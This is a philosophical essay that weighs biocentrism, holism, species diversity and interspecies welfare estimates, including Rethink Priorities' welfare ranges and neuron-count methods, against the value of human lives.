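Even without a total to maximise, the idea that all organisms have equal worth is hard to live by. The critic Gene Spitler objected that it would make killing wildflowers as bad as killing people. Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, answered this and other objections and maintained that the outlook is reasonable. Attfield finds Taylor's practical rules defensible, because they allow people to meet their needs, but thinks they are inconsistent with his claim of equality. Goodpaster had an easier task because he never claimed that all organisms count equally. He answered the objection that nobody can live without killing by saying that respect for all life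 calls for "sensitivity and awareness, not for suicide", and that it should make us sensitive to what we destroy and lead us to favour gentler ways of farming and doing research.

### Weights for a consequentialist

Attfield, a consequentialist, judges actions by the value of their results. He thinks an environmental ethic could aim to promote or preserve valuable states, such as flourishing, in people and other organisms. He says equal interests should count equally, but organisms have different interests. An oak has an interest in health, while a person also has interests in friendship and in carrying out plans.

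This explains why a person counts for more than an oak, but not how much more, and a consequentialist needs to know. Suppose a family's new house would destroy a million meadow plants. If the loss of each plant counts for a millionth as much as the family's gain, the total loss equals the gain. If it counts for a billionth, the gain is a thousand times greater than the total loss. Regan doubted that anyone could find such numbers. He already found it unclear how many surviving caribou would be worth a given loss to oil investors in northern Canada, and he thought the difficulty would be worse for beings that aren't conscious. Attfield replies that a consequentialist environmental ethic is feasible, but such an ethic would need at least rough weights to be usable.

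Giving each organism a very small weight doesn't solve the problem, because there are so many organisms. If each of the 10²⁰ or so microbes per person had 10⁻¹⁹ of a person's welfare, microbes would together have ten times as much welfare as humanity. A consequentialist who counts additional lives as additional value would then have a reason to want more microbes, much as Mautner did when he counted kilograms.

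### How many bacteria equal one person?

The philosopher John Nolt argues that biocentrists can't avoid this kind of comparison. He grants that a human's welfare is vastly greater and more valuable than a bacterium's. But if it were infinitely greater, biocentrism about individuals would have little point, because no number of microbes could outweigh even a small part of one person's welfare, and we could agree that bacteria count without changing anything we do.

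Nolt denies that there are any infinite differences in welfare among living things, partly because of how they evolved. We can reconstruct the reasoning as follows. Every person descends from single-celled organisms through an unbroken line of parents and offspring. The line has a finite number of generations, and each offspring was much like its parent. If welfare never increased by more than some finite factor in one generation, the total increase would also be finite. For example, if welfare rose by one part in a million in each of a hundred million generations, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. For a person to have infinitely more welfare than a microbe, at least one parent in the line must have had offspring with infinitely more welfare than its own, which is hard to believe.

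If the ratio is finite, then some number of bacteria together have at least as much welfare as one person. Nolt concludes only that their total would not be *less* than the person's. This is slightly weaker because some kinds of welfare might be too different to rank precisely, and if two things can't be ranked, neither is less than the other.

The argument doesn't establish how large N is, and almost everything of practical importance depends on that. The figures below compare people and bacteria over the same period, based on an assumed weight of a trillionth of a gram per bacterium.

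| If N is | Then |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | the bacteria in one person's gut have at least as much welfare as the person |
| 5 × 10¹⁶ | a 50-kilogram person has as much welfare as 50 kilograms of bacteria |
| 10²⁰ | all the bacteria and archaea on Earth have about as much welfare as humanity |
| 10⁴³ | all of them together have a ten-trillionth of one person's welfare |

In the second row, replacing humanity with an equal mass of bacteria would leave total welfare unchanged. So a biocentrist who adds up welfare can't use the replacement test to show that people are worth more than the bacteria, unless N is larger than it is in that row.

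There are three main ways to respond. A sentientist will say that bacteria have no welfare, so any number of them adds up to zero. The evolutionary argument doesn't rule this out. If welfare requires feeling, it was zero for all our ancestors up to some point and slightly more than zero after that. There need not have been a large jump between generations, because the first feelings could have been very faint. But this response isn't available to biocentrists who think, as Nolt assumes from the start, that having a biological good is the same as having welfare.

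Another response is to refuse to add welfare across organisms. No bacterium has more than its own tiny share of welfare, and no larger being enjoys the total. Biocentrists who think in terms of respect may find this natural, since they never needed a total. But they must then find another way to explain why destroying a forest is worse than felling one tree. They could say that each tree has its own claim and that the logger who destroys a forest wrongs more of them. Once they count the number of wrongs, though, they need a reason why enough wrongs to bacteria can't outweigh a wrong to a person. A less drastic option is to allow adding in general but hold that some goods outrank any number of others.

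Finally, a biocentrist can accept the result and say that N is so large that it never affects a real decision. A value of 10⁴³ would support this, because Earth has far fewer bacteria than that. But the 10⁴³ came from invented growth rates, and other rates that are just as easy to invent would give 10¹³, which would make taking antibiotics a serious moral matter. We can't measure a bacterium's welfare by asking how it feels or what it would choose, and we can't derive a number from a list of its biological functions. Someone who insists that N must be enormous is probably relying on a prior conviction that people matter far more than bacteria, which is reasonable but doesn't come from biocentrism.

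## Does it help if the organisms belong to many species?

A biocentrist who counts only the claims of individual organisms has no reason to prefer a forest of a thousand species to a plantation with as many healthy trees. Many people prefer the forest, and they may feel the same way about one of the worlds that could replace humanity, in which thousands of species, from mosses to fish, together weigh as much as 8 billion people.

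We can't explain why such a world would make up for losing us just by counting its species. People are one species out of perhaps 8.75 million, so by that count our extinction would be a loss of about 0.00001%, and a net gain if it saved two other species. Anyone who thinks variety could compensate for the loss of people has to say what makes it valuable and how much each kind of organism adds.

### Angels, stones and copies of Virgil

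The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas rejected the argument that, since an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. In an early commentary, quoted in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*, he wrote that an angel is better than a stone, "yet two natures are better than one only". He thought the perfection of the universe depends on how many natures it contains, not on how many individuals share one of them.

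Aquinas argued in *Contra Gentiles* that God made creatures to resemble him, but that no single kind of creature can resemble him fully. A second creature of the same kind resembles him in the same respects as the first, whereas a creature of another kind can add something the first lacked. Aquinas also thought a creature is more like God if it can do good to others, just as a thing that lights up its surroundings is more like the sun than one that merely shines. This requires creatures with unequal powers. In *The Diversity among Things in General*, part of his later *Summa Theologiae*, he compares the universe to an animal, which would be ruined if all its parts had the dignity of its eyes.

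In this theory, the number of individuals matters only as a means. A species whose members die needs many of them to last, while a kind whose members cannot die needs only one. Aquinas denied that anyone could aim at number for its own sake, because it has no limit. If two worlds were better than one, three would be better than two, and so on without end.

None of this supports replacing people with mosses, beetles and fish. Aquinas ranked plants above minerals, animals above plants and humans above other animals, and he argued that a perfect universe must include creatures with intellect, since only they can know God's goodness. Beetles can't meet that requirement, though angels could. Taken alone, his argument does imply that the number of people matters only for our species' survival. It also depends on a belief about God's purpose, so someone without that belief needs another reason to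 want every kind of creature represented.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made similar claims in his *Theodicy* (1710), in reply to Pierre Bayle, who had asked how an infinitely good God could permit vice and misery. Leibniz answered that the happiness of rational creatures is the main part of God's plan, but not all of it. He grants in section 118 that God values a man more than a lion, but doubts that one man matters more to God in every way than "the whole of lion-kind". He writes in section 124 that "to multiply one and the same thing only would be superfluity", giving the example of a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

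The comparison with lions is between one man and a whole species, so it leaves open whether all the lions could make up for all the people. The library is a poor model for a population. A second copy of Virgil adds little because the owner can already read the first, but a second person has a life of their own, which goes well or badly for them whatever happens to the first person. If a fire killed 999 of a thousand people, it would be no comfort that humanity was still represented. Leibniz also used variety to explain why God was right to let some creatures be unhappy, which suggests that people who value variety should say how much misery they would accept for it.

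### The good of the biotic community

Holism, the view that species or ecosystems have value beyond that of their members, doesn't depend on Aquinas's theology. Its best-known version is the land ethic that the American conservationist Aldo Leopold proposed in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold judged actions by whether they helped or harmed the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, which includes soils and waters as well as plants and animals.

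Valuing the integrity of an ecological community differs from wanting as many species as possible. Releasing fifty foreign fish into a lake increases the number of species there, at least for a while, but damages the community's integrity.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended Leopold's view that we have obligations to land that go beyond self-interest. *J. Baird Callicott on Value* (2008) reproduces his argument that if we can value people for their own sake, we can value land in the same way. That may be true, but it shows only that people can care about land for its own sake, as they can about a football club.

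In *Animal Liberation*, Callicott (1980) contrasted the land ethic with the animal movement, which treats pain as the ultimate evil and counts only sentient animals. The land ethic also covers plants, soils and waters, and it permits hunting. According to Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment*, Callicott held at the time that only the community has intrinsic value, while its members matter for what they contribute to it. On this view, we ought to cull deer that are destroying a forest, and some bacteria may deserve more respect than dogs because the economy of nature depends on them more.

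People are members of the community too. J. Baird Callicott suggested, in a passage that appears in *J. Baird Callicott on Misanthropy* (2008), that since we are omnivores, there should perhaps be about twice as many of us as bears, allowing for differences of size. He called a human population of more than four billion a global disaster for the biotic community. There are probably somewhat more than a million bears today, so if we took the suggestion literally and ignored size, the right number of people would be two or three million, less than a thousandth of the present population.

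Tom Regan called this kind of view "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He imagined having to kill either a rare wildflower or a human being, who belongs to a plentiful species. If only the community matters and the flower contributes more to it, we should apparently kill the human. Regan thought individuals have rights that the good of a larger whole can't override.

Callicott later repudiated many of the essay's conclusions. He did so in a reply to Jamieson, who had recalled the essay's harsh words about domestic animals and the people who want to liberate them. Callicott explained that he had been trying to stop people from confusing environmental ethics with animal liberation. He came to believe that individuals, as well as communities, have intrinsic value. In *The Land Ethic*, he also set out to relate Leopold's view to human dignity and human rights.

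To settle conflicts, Callicott proposed that duties to older and closer communities, such as families, should take precedence over duties to newer and more impersonal ones, and that stronger interests should take precedence over weaker ones. Both principles seem to favor the person over the wildflower. Critics have replied that he doesn't explain clearly enough how to identify and compare communities. *Inherit the Wasteland* describes a broader dilemma that critics pose for holists. If holists add enough protection for individuals, their theory may no longer be holism, but if they don't, they must accept that the good of the whole can override significant human interests.

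Adding the protection seems better, even if it means giving up the name. One can consistently care about people and ecosystems separately. But then the concern for individuals is what protects people, and the theory no longer implies that a thriving ecosystem would make up for losing them.

The philosopher Holmes Rolston placed the value in species instead. In *Environmental Ethics* (1988), he describes a species as a historical line of life that each organism carries on for a while, and calls extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it destroys the form as well as the individuals. He defended a plan to shoot about 2,000 feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, to save three endangered plant species. Goats can suffer and plants presumably can't, so anyone who supports such a plan for the plants' own sake must think species matter a great deal.

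### A thousand pigeons

To test whether species membership matters in itself, we need a case where the individuals are otherwise alike. The philosopher Ronald Sandler discusses one with the legal scholar Michael Livermore on UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast* (2022). A project that has to go ahead will kill either a thousand common pigeons or the last thousand "smigeons", Sandler's name for a rare species with the same intelligence and habits as the pigeons.

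This is a replacement test with headcount, mass and welfare roughly equal. Sandler thinks, as many people would, that killing the smigeons is worse. Since the deaths and suffering are the same, he looks for the difference in what else the world would lose: a distinctive way of living, a unique piece of natural history and everything that might have evolved from them.

Another difference is that common pigeons would soon breed and make up their losses, whereas no smigeon would ever hatch again. Losing the smigeons might therefore leave the world with fewer birds for thousands of years. We can remove this difference by supposing that pigeons would move into the smigeons' empty habitat and live just as well there. The future would then contain the same number of birds, equally well off, whichever group died. If it still seems worse to lose the smigeons, the reason must be something other than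 the birds' welfare.

Even then, the case shows only that a species can count for something when everything else is equal. To learn how much it counts, we would have to raise the number of pigeons. Someone who would let a thousand pigeons die to save the smigeons might refuse to let a million die, and might not sacrifice even one person.

Sandler's account of the value of species also makes that value a poor substitute for people. He thinks species have final value, meaning that we should value them for what they are and not only for their uses. But he doesn't think we can justify claiming that they would have value if nobody were around. In his view, valuing a species is fitting for creatures like us once we understand its history, much as knowing when and why an artist painted a picture can make it fitting to admire the picture. He also doubts that a species has interests, because we can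 harm individual wolves but it is hard to see how we could harm *Canis lupus*. On this view, if a planet had ten million species but no people left, nobody there could value the species as they deserve.

### Giving each extra member less weight

An agent could make its target favour variety by counting each extra member of a species for less than the one before. *Moral Weight Doesn't Accrue Linearly*, a discussion on an internet forum, starts from the judgement that it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. A simple way to capture this is to take the square root of each species' population before adding them up. The first fall then lowers the total by 31.6 and the second by only 0.5.

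Suppose an agent has 100 units of food, and an animal of species A needs 1 unit while an animal of species B needs 4. An agent maximising headcount will choose 100 of A and none of B, because a plain total favours whichever species needs the least food per animal. An agent maximising √a + √b, where a and b are the numbers of each species, will choose 80 of A and 5 of B.

| Number of A | Number of B | Headcount | √a + √b |
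|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.00 |
| 96 | 1 | 97 | 10.80 |
| 80 | 5 | 85 | 11.18 |
| 52 | 12 | 64 | 10.68 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 5.00 |

We can find the best mixture by comparing what one more unit of food would add if given to each species. A unit given to A adds about 1/(2√a). A unit given to B adds about 1/(8√b), because each B needs four units. These amounts are equal at the best mixture, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving food to the species where it adds more. That gives √a = 4√b, or a = 16b. Since a + 4b = 100, b = 5 and a = 80.

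This target keeps both species, but with only a sixteenth as many B as A, although each B needs just four times the resources. In general, a species' numbers fall with the square of the resources each member needs, which disadvantages large animals such as people. Suppose an agent can divide humanity's 0.4 billion tonnes of biomass between people and ants. Ten million ants weigh as much as one person, so the best mixture under this target has 100 trillion ants for every person, or almost 80 quadrillion ants and 800 people in total.

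More variety makes things worse for us. If there were a thousand species of ant instead of one, the best mixture would include a single person. With ten thousand species it would include nobody, because one person would add fewer points than giving up ten million ants would lose.

The formula also gives each person very little weight when there are many people. Today's 8 billion people would contribute about 89,400 points, and if a million of them died, the total would fall by only 5.6. Losing the last thousand smigeons would lower the total by 31.6 points, as much as the deaths of about 5.7 million people. An agent could avoid this by multiplying the human term by a large number, but then that number, rather than the preference for variety, would protect people.

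One contributor to the forum discussion prefers a ceiling on each species' total value to a square root, so that the value of all chickens approaches about a third of the value of one human, however many chickens there are. If every other species had the same ceiling, 8.75 million species together could never outweigh more than about 2.9 million people. A larger human population would therefore outweigh them all, but only if the ceiling doesn't apply to humans.

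Another contributor imagines a million elephants on a planet that nobody from Earth can ever reach. If extra elephants count for less, the distant ones seem to make it less important to save the last thousand elephants here, so what we ought to do on Earth would depend on what lives on a planet we can't reach. Someone could reply that only elephants we can interact with affect how much others count. But then, if we could travel between the two planets, the importance of saving the same thousand elephants might change during the journey.

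A third contributor suggests that two kinds of value have become mixed up. People value the elephant as a species, partly because they find it beautiful and partly because they may want the animals or their genes later. They can do this without thinking that an elephant's pain matters less because there are other elephants. We could therefore add up individual welfare in the ordinary way and give a separate bonus for each species that survives. This has the large advantage of not discounting anyone's suffering. But a species would get the whole bonus with just enough members to keep it going, so the bonus by itself would justify only a small human population.

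### Measuring how different two kinds are

The square-root rule and bonuses both depend on where biologists draw the line between species. If taxonomists decide that 100 beetles thought to be one species belong to two, with 50 in each, their score under the square-root rule rises from 10 to 14.1, even though the beetles haven't changed. Livermore notes in *Valuing Diversity* (2024) that scientists use several definitions of a species for different purposes. He adds that a measure based on types treats two species of ant as being as different from each other as an ant is from a primate.

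The economist Martin Weitzman proposed measuring the diversity of a set by the distances between its members. As Livermore describes it, we start with any member, find the one closest to it and write down the distance between them. We then find the remaining member closest to either of those two, write down that distance, and continue until every member is included. The sum of these distances is the set's diversity. An exact copy adds nothing, because its distance from the original is zero.

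The distance between two species could be the time since their last common ancestor. That is roughly 6 million years for humans and chimpanzees, 250 million for geckos and tuataras (New Zealand reptiles that are the last of their order), and 320 million for either mammal and either reptile. The diversity of the four species is therefore 6 + 320 + 250 = 576 million years. Losing the tuatara would reduce it by 250 million years, while losing humans would reduce it by only 6 million.

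This result is sensible for a biologist deciding which branches of the evolutionary tree to protect. But it is an absurd measure of what would be lost if people disappeared, because a count of years barely reflects most of what sets us apart from chimpanzees, such as science and literature. The count also ignores population size, so it would be the same for two people as for 8 billion.

### Variety of experience

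Livermore thinks the variety worth having is variety of experience. On his view, which he calls heteric welfarism (from the Greek for "different"), a world is better, other things being equal, if its inhabitants experience life in more varied ways. He thinks total welfare and its fair distribution matter too. He sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful world and Moore's heap of filth, because nobody experiences either.

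Livermore's main example is a society that plans to send out ships as permanent space colonies, each with about a million people grown from frozen embryos. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries genetic copies of the same founders, which makes the ships easier to produce, so the society can send more of them. Under the Unique Plan, it sends fewer ships, each with different founders. Livermore stipulates that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere, that everyone's life is worth living, and that the Identical Plan produces more total welfare even after allowing for the risk that identical colonies fail in the same way. If the Unique Plan still seems better in some respect, variety must matter apart from its effect on total welfare.

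Some people understandably won't share this intuition, since each colonist enjoys their own life, and a similar life around another star takes nothing away from it. But Livermore claims only that there is *some* reason to favour the Unique Plan, which a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh.

Livermore's theory gives us a reason to save smigeons if they experience the world differently from pigeons, but not if they differ only in ancestry. It gives no direct reason to protect endangered plants, assuming that they feel nothing. Under it, the extinction of the Neanderthals and the disappearance of human languages and ways of life are also losses. The theory could also give us a reason to create new kinds of experience. Livermore mentions synthetic organisms and artificial intelligence as possible sources, but warns that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

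Livermore suggests describing each life as a distribution of experiences and measuring how far apart the distributions are, though he doesn't claim that anyone can yet calculate this. A Sumerian farmer and an American student would then be further apart than two American students. This approach gives people much more weight than applying Weitzman's measure to ancestry does. Humanity contains a great many different lives, so losing it would count for much more than losing one species from a list. Even so, the billionth life probably adds less variety than the thousandth, and a few million well-chosen people might cover most of the human range.

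Giving extra weight to unusual lives can also be unfair. Suppose there is only enough medicine to save a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. Livermore admits that his theory gives a reason to save the first group, which may conflict with treating people with equal respect. He suggests that equal respect may matter more in this case, but that diversity could matter more in deciding who gets a scarce fertility treatment, since that affects who will exist.

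A more serious problem is that misery can be varied too. If every unusual experience added value, it could be better for someone to suffer in a rare way than to enjoy an ordinary life. Livermore therefore counts only the variety of positive experiences, and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Even this version implies, as he acknowledges, that making one person happier and nobody worse off could make the world worse if that person's life became sufficiently less distinctive. Anyone who rejects this implication could use variety only to break ties between worlds with equal welfare, but then variety would never justify giving up any welfare.

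### What variety could make up for

Adding variety to a target gives an agent a reason not to fill the planet with timber or bacteria, which fixes one defect of maximising mass or headcount. Valuing variety also explains why many people would choose the smigeons over the pigeons. Whether variety could make up for the loss of people depends on how much it is worth compared with their lives. We can't learn that from the pigeon case, because the birds on both sides have equally good lives.

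Suppose instead that the project will kill either the last thousand smigeons or a thousand people. Few of those who would save the smigeons from being replaced by pigeons would choose them over the people. A defender of variety could reply that a million species would outweigh a thousand people, or even 8 billion people. This view is consistent, but it needs a separate argument, because someone can prefer the world with more species when two worlds are equally happy without accepting it.

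We also can't tell from a list of species how well anyone's life is going. A planet where 8 billion people flourish and one where they live in agony could have exactly the same species.

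## How much welfare does a given amount of life contain?

A tonne of living matter might be 20 people, 500 chickens or a single tree. To work out how much welfare it contains, we need the number of individuals, N, and three estimates about them. One is p, the probability that they are sentient. Another is their welfare range, r, which is the distance between the best and worst momentary states they can experience, relative to a human's. We also need s, the average position of their lives within that range, from −1 at the bottom, through 0, where life is neither good nor bad, to +1 at the top. If the best and worst states are equally far from zero, the group's expected welfare at any moment is

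W = N × p × r × s,

where one unit is the welfare of one person at the top of the human range.

The values of s in this example are invented. The figure of one third for chickens already allows for the chance that they feel nothing.

| One tonne of | N | p × r | s | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (50 kg each) | 20 | 1 | +0.5 | +10 |
| Chickens (2 kg each) | 500 | 1/3 | −0.2 | −33 |
| Tree | 1 | 0, if trees feel nothing | none | 0 |

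Each chicken is only slightly badly off, but a tonne of chickens contains 25 times as many individuals as a tonne of people. If the chickens' average welfare were +0.2, their total would be +33, more than the total for a tonne of people.

### Which organisms feel anything?

Animals make up less than 1% of living mass. Nearly all the rest is plants and microbes, which have no nervous system. Plants respond to damage, for example by releasing chemicals when insects chew them, but something can respond without feeling anything, as a smoke alarm does. Most scientists who study sentience look for it in animals with nervous systems, so p is zero or very low for over 99% of living mass.

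To judge whether animals feel pain, researchers look for behaviour that a simple reflex wouldn't explain. For *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a kind of shell they liked less. A reflex would presumably work the same way in any shell, so the crabs seem to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. This is some evidence of pain but not proof, because a mechanism could combine the two signals without any feeling.

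The research organisation Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp or salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates it studied. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, from the same project, gives average probabilities of 43% for crabs, 30% for ants, 26% for spiders and 8% for earthworms. For the nematode *C. elegans*, the average is 7% but the median is only 0.4%, because a few high estimates pull the average up. The average is the appropriate figure for calculating expected welfare. Using the median instead would make the total for nematodes about seventeen times smaller, which matters because they are so numerous.

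These percentages are researchers' judgements and often rest on little evidence. In an overview of its work on shrimp, Rethink Priorities notes that few studies have tested whether shrimp are sentient and that some commentators doubt the results.

### Estimating a welfare range

*A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* points out that to judge whether docking a pig's tail is worse than trimming a chicken's beak, we need to know how good or bad each animal can feel. Between 2021 and 2023, a Rethink Priorities project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer tried to estimate this for 11 farmed species.

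The project assumed hedonism, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. An animal's welfare range then depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. Nobody can measure this intensity directly, so the team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings might signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. Each theory suggests abilities that might go with more intense feelings.

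The team then searched the scientific literature for more than 100 such traits. These included parental care, a self-concept, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. The team used several models to turn the findings into welfare ranges, and drew random samples from the models to get a spread of estimates for each species. It took the best human state to be the average welfare of a person in full health, not the most intense pleasure anyone could have.

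Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where people see a steady glow, which may mean that they experience more in each second. The team gave this idea partial weight in its estimates, which is one reason an animal's estimate can exceed a human's. The team also multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient, so the results combine p and r.

| | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean | Mean in the later book |
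|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0–0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 | 0.018 | none |

The first two columns are Rethink Priorities' published estimates, and the third comes from a slightly different run of the same calculation. The last column is from *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), the book Fischer edited after the project ended.

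The book raised the mean figure for shrimp by about 40%, from 0.19 to 0.27. The increase looks almost ninefold if the new mean is compared with the old median, 0.031. The book also leaves out silkworms, which are larvae. Fischer's team had included them to see what the models implied, not because it thought the models suited them.

A range of one third compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment, so comparing whole lives also requires their lengths. If a chicken raised for meat lives six weeks and a person lives 80 years, it would take about 2,000 chickens, not three, to match one person's lifetime capacity for welfare. The momentary range is still the right figure for a tonne of chickens at a given moment, because farmers replace the birds they slaughter, which keeps the total weight constant.

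### How far to trust the figures

Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders. Its estimate of a pig's welfare range runs from almost nothing to slightly more than a human's, which is too wide to settle many practical questions. The team was more willing to commit to orders of magnitude. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it was 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another, and 60% confident that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those of the nonhuman vertebrates. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer still stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than ours.

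The models record traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. A shrimp and a person might both be capable of reversal learning, but the person could be far better at it. Rethink Priorities concedes that the results could change significantly if this ability had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. The team also notes that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal *lacks* a trait. This could inflate the estimates, since evidence of a trait raises an animal's estimate and there is little contrary evidence to lower it. The team replies that it counted missing data against the animals, and that this objection might justify reducing the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

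The models can produce rankings that their own makers doubt. The median welfare range is 0.071 for bees and 0.056 for salmon, but the team finds it implausible that bees have the larger range. It kept the result because the two sets of estimates overlap a great deal and it had no principled way to change the scores.

The animal figures also assume hedonism. If knowledge and friendship make a life better in themselves, people may have a much larger welfare range than animals that can't have them. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds but not by much more, because pleasure and pain are still very important in most other theories. A cut of two thirds would give a chicken a range of about 0.11, and the tonne of chickens in the example would come to −11 instead of −33, only just outweighing the people's +10.

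Other people have relied heavily on these placeholders. A 2025 post, *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, says that almost every discussion of animal welfare on its forum quotes them, and asks whether someone should repeat the exercise. A second team that chose its own traits and models would be a useful check, especially for shrimp and insects.

### Counting neurons

A simpler method is to compare the number of neurons in different animals' brains. Budolfson and Spears, in *Optimal climate policy including animal welfare*, propose this as a rough way to include animals in economic models. If an animal has n neurons and a human has h, its potential for welfare relative to a human's is

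r = (n/h)^ψ,

where the exponent ψ (psi) controls how quickly the potential falls as neurons become fewer. If ψ is 1, an animal with half as many neurons has half the potential. If ψ is 2, it has a quarter.

Chickens have about 220 million neurons and people about 86 billion. The next table shows what different exponents imply for a single chicken and for the tonne of chickens, with s held at −0.2.

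| ψ | Chicken's range | Welfare in a tonne of chickens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 0.19 | 0.32 | −32 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.0000065 | −0.00065 |

The tonne of people still comes to +10, so the chickens outweigh them in the first two rows but not in the others. Budolfson and Spears use exponents of 1 and 2, along with versions that give insects or fish no weight. They suggest testing whether a policy recommendation holds under all of these, and don't choose between them.

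Applying a small exponent to neuron counts would roughly reproduce Rethink Priorities' results. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* is a 2025 forum post whose author reports in a comment that an exponent of 0.19 explains about 79% of the variation in the book's estimates. With that exponent, an animal would need roughly 200,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the range. So the two methods differ mainly in how much additional neurons increase the range. The post's author prefers a compromise, the geometric mean of Rethink Priorities' estimate for an animal and the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. This gives a chicken 0.029, about a tenth of Rethink Priorities' figure.

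It isn't clear why capacity for welfare should rise in direct proportion to the number of neurons. An African elephant has roughly three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. If ψ were 1, an elephant could suffer three times as intensely as we can. Budolfson and Spears allow for counting only certain neurons, perhaps those like the ones in the human neocortex, but then we need to know which neurons produce feelings. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in Lit Hub's extract from *The Moral Circle* (2025) that even if welfare generally rises with the number of neurons, ten times as many might bring five times as much welfare, or twenty.

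Something about the brain must explain how intensely an animal can feel, and a shrimp has perhaps a millionth as many neurons as a human. It would be surprising if so large a gap made almost no difference. A method based mainly on behaviour could miss the effect, because fairly small neural circuits can produce complicated behaviour.

### Can anyone compare different species?

The philosopher Heather Browning doubts that the data can settle such comparisons. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, she describes the problem as underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence supports more than one conclusion. Suppose that a stressful event doubles the level of a stress hormone in a pig but raises it by only half in a sheep. The pig may have suffered more, or the two may have suffered equally, with the pig's body releasing more of the hormone for the same distress. We couldn't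 find out which is true by measuring the hormone more accurately, because we still wouldn't know how the hormone relates to the feeling.

We face the same problem with other people, since nobody can feel someone else's headache. We deal with it by assuming that people with similar bodies and behaviour have similar experiences. Browning examines how far we can rely on such assumptions. They are reasonable for two hens of the same breed, and more doubtful for a hen and a pig. A person and a shrimp, whose ancestors separated over half a billion years ago, are much less similar.

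Browning's objection applies to neurons and behavioural traits as well as hormones. Averaging more models doesn't remove it if they all depend on an assumed link between what we can observe and what animals feel. But some estimates can still be better than others. Evidence that shrimp feel nothing, or that chickens lack some important form of distress, would be a reason to revise the figures.

Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, argues that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, rejecting the common assumption that animals with greater cognitive capacities can fare better or worse than other animals. Sebo describes how one could reach a view like this by judging each life only by the standards of its own kind, so that the best possible ant life is no worse than the best possible elephant life. If chickens have the same welfare range as people, the first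 row of the neuron table applies, and the tonne of chickens comes to −100.

### When small estimates meet very large numbers

The number of microbes is as much of a problem for this calculation as it is for biocentrists who add up welfare. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* extends Rethink Priorities' early models to microbes. It squares the 6.8% probability that nematodes are sentient to get 0.46% for bacteria, and gives bacteria a welfare range of 0.0083 if they are sentient. Multiplying the two gives about 0.00004 per bacterium. With 10³⁰ bacteria, their combined range is almost 5 quadrillion times humanity's. Plants have over six times the biomass of bacteria, but there are far fewer of them, so their combined range is only 3.5% of humanity's.

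Much of this result comes from how one of the models handles uncertainty. It averages 37 traits related to pleasure and pain, and a trait that an organism probably lacks still scores 12.5%, the midpoint between 0 and 25%. A single such trait gives even the simplest organism at least 0.0034 of a human's welfare range, if it is sentient. The author criticises the models for this, but still expects microbes to matter more than animals.

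Fischer replied that the team never meant its models to apply to plants, nematodes or microbes, and that estimating their welfare would need a separate project. He acknowledged that there is no precise point at which the probability of sentience becomes too low for the method. That is a fair defence of the estimates for pigs and chickens, but anyone who wants to maximise total welfare still needs a figure for bacteria. For all the bacteria on Earth to have no more than humanity's combined welfare range, p × r would have to be below about 10⁻²⁰, and no behavioural experiment could distinguish that from 10⁻⁵. We therefore have to make a judgement, and I think we should treat bacteria as having no welfare, because there is no good evidence that they feel anything and the large total comes from the assumptions of the calculation.

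### Are most animals' lives good?

We can't tell from an animal's welfare range whether its life is good. Suppose a chicken's range is 10 units. Its best and worst states might be +5 and −5, or +1 and −9. Moving a quarter of the way from neutral to the worst state would lower its welfare by 1.25 units in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

Budolfson and Spears multiply an animal's potential welfare by f, the fraction of it that the animal actually realises. They suggest setting f to 1 for all non-human animals in many applications, because populations vary much more than individual welfare does. This simplifies the calculation, but it treats every wild animal as flourishing, so adding more of them always increases the calculated total, even if their lives are bad and adding more actually decreases welfare.

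One reason to think many wild lives are bad is that most animals have far more offspring than can survive. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average only two offspring that breed. Nearly all the others die young, many by starving or being eaten.

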